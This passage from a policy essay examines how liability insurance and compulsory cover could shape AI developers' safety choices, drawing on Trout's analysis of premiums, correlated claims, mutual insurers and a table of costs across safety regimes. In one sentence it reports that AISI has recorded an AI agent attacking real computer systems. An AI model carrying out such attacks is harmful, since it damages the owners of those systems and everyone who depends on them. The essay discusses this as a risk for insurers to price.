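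Trout puts the typical annual price of technology errors and omissions insurance at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy's limit. At that rate, a lender would pay $15,000 to $150,000 a year for $5 million of similar cover. An insurer collecting that premium could not spend $500,000 testing the scoring model. It could much more easily ask whether clerks review refusals, whether the lender keeps logs and who can switch the system off. Those questions might improve supervision, but a lender could also answer them with the kind of nominal review that some companies use to satisfy the GDPR.

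An insurer with a thousand customers using the same model could split the cost of testing it among them, at $500 each. But a single flaw in that model could produce a thousand claims in the same month. Insurance only works if most customers don't have losses at the same time, so the insurer might limit cover for a popular model instead of studying it. Competing insurers could also copy the insurer's conclusions without paying for the tests.

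After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever else was responsible, so it might recover something from the developer. It has the money and expertise for a large case, which a small lender lacks. But it acquires only the lender's rights, and a standard AI contract may limit what the lender can recover to a year's fees.

People in the industry told Trout that underwriters pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. An insurer writing a policy of that size for a frontier developer could justify hiring specialists to test the model, much as American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers. The pollution studies that Trout reviews suggest a similar pattern. Insurance against frequent small releases sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seemed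 to reduce harm.

Even a specialist might miss the failures that matter most for alignment. Trout finds that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well even with little data, but badly underestimate dangers that nobody has considered. Examples include terrorism before the attacks of September 2001 and losses from long business closures during the Covid pandemic. An insurer could now price the risk that an agent attacks real computer systems, because AISI has recorded this happening. It would have much more trouble pricing misbehaviour that no tester had seen.

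### Compulsory cover

The European Parliament's draft would have required frontend operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, argue that such a duty makes sense only where an activity may cause serious damage and could bankrupt the liable party. In their example, a restaurant robot that drops its plates might ruin the carpet, which the owner can afford to replace, or burn a customer, for which the damages could be much higher. An owner who fears such a claim has reason to buy insurance without a law requiring it.

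Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to weaken care when insurers cannot observe it, though it tends to improve care when they can. He also warns that the requirement may shut out parties with few assets, including some whose activities are worthwhile. A small company with a useful medical model might be unable to afford a premium that a large competitor with a worse model could easily pay.

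Trout compares two mandates. The worse one would make many developers and operators carry modest policies, with limits of perhaps $100 million, for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would spread their effort thinly, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it, and wait for claims before learning how to price the risk. The largest companies would use their captive insurers. The European Parliament's draft comes close to this, since it would have spread insurance over many operators and set low caps on compensation.

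Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a minimum of about $2 billion in coverage from a highly rated insurer, and could not use an insurer it owns. The policy could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The mandate would fill a gap in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which covers similar disasters but doesn't require insurance.

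The Ramakrishnan example shows how much insurance cover would be needed. Suppose the insurance pays first, the developer loses its own $5 billion if the harm exceeds the cover, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

| Compulsory cover | Developer's cost, basic regime | Developer's cost, advanced regime | Developer's cost, comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
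| $2 billion | $80 million | $85 million | $207 million |
| $20 billion | $260 million | $175 million | $225 million |

With $2 billion of cover, the developer would still choose the basic regime by a small margin. With $20 billion, it would choose the advanced one. It would choose the comprehensive regime only with more than $32.5 billion of cover, which is beyond what Trout thinks commercial insurers can provide to one company.

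Real premiums might have a larger effect because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At 8 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year. If moving from the basic to the advanced regime cut the premium by a quarter, the developer would save $40 million a year, enough to pay for the whole improvement. But if the insurer couldn't tell the two regimes apart, it couldn't offer that discount, and the high premium would only make AI more expensive.

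Trout expects that above about $500 million, ordinary insurers would refuse to offer any cover, and a mandate could then halt frontier development. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers would not cooperate, the government could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint association, at higher premiums. A mutual would return its surplus to the developers and could borrow their engineers. It could also pay for basic safety research that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

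Such an insurer might have more influence through its conditions than through its prices. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run OpenAI or xAI very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against accidents, because they believe much more than that depends on the race to build advanced AI. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, a premium of $160 million would not change their plans either. Refusing to insure them might change those plans, if the law required insurance to train or release a model. Weil favours such a requirement, with more cover required for more dangerous models, because it would bring in a more cautious decision-maker than the developer. Under Trout's preferred arrangement, however, the developers would own the insurer that made the decision.
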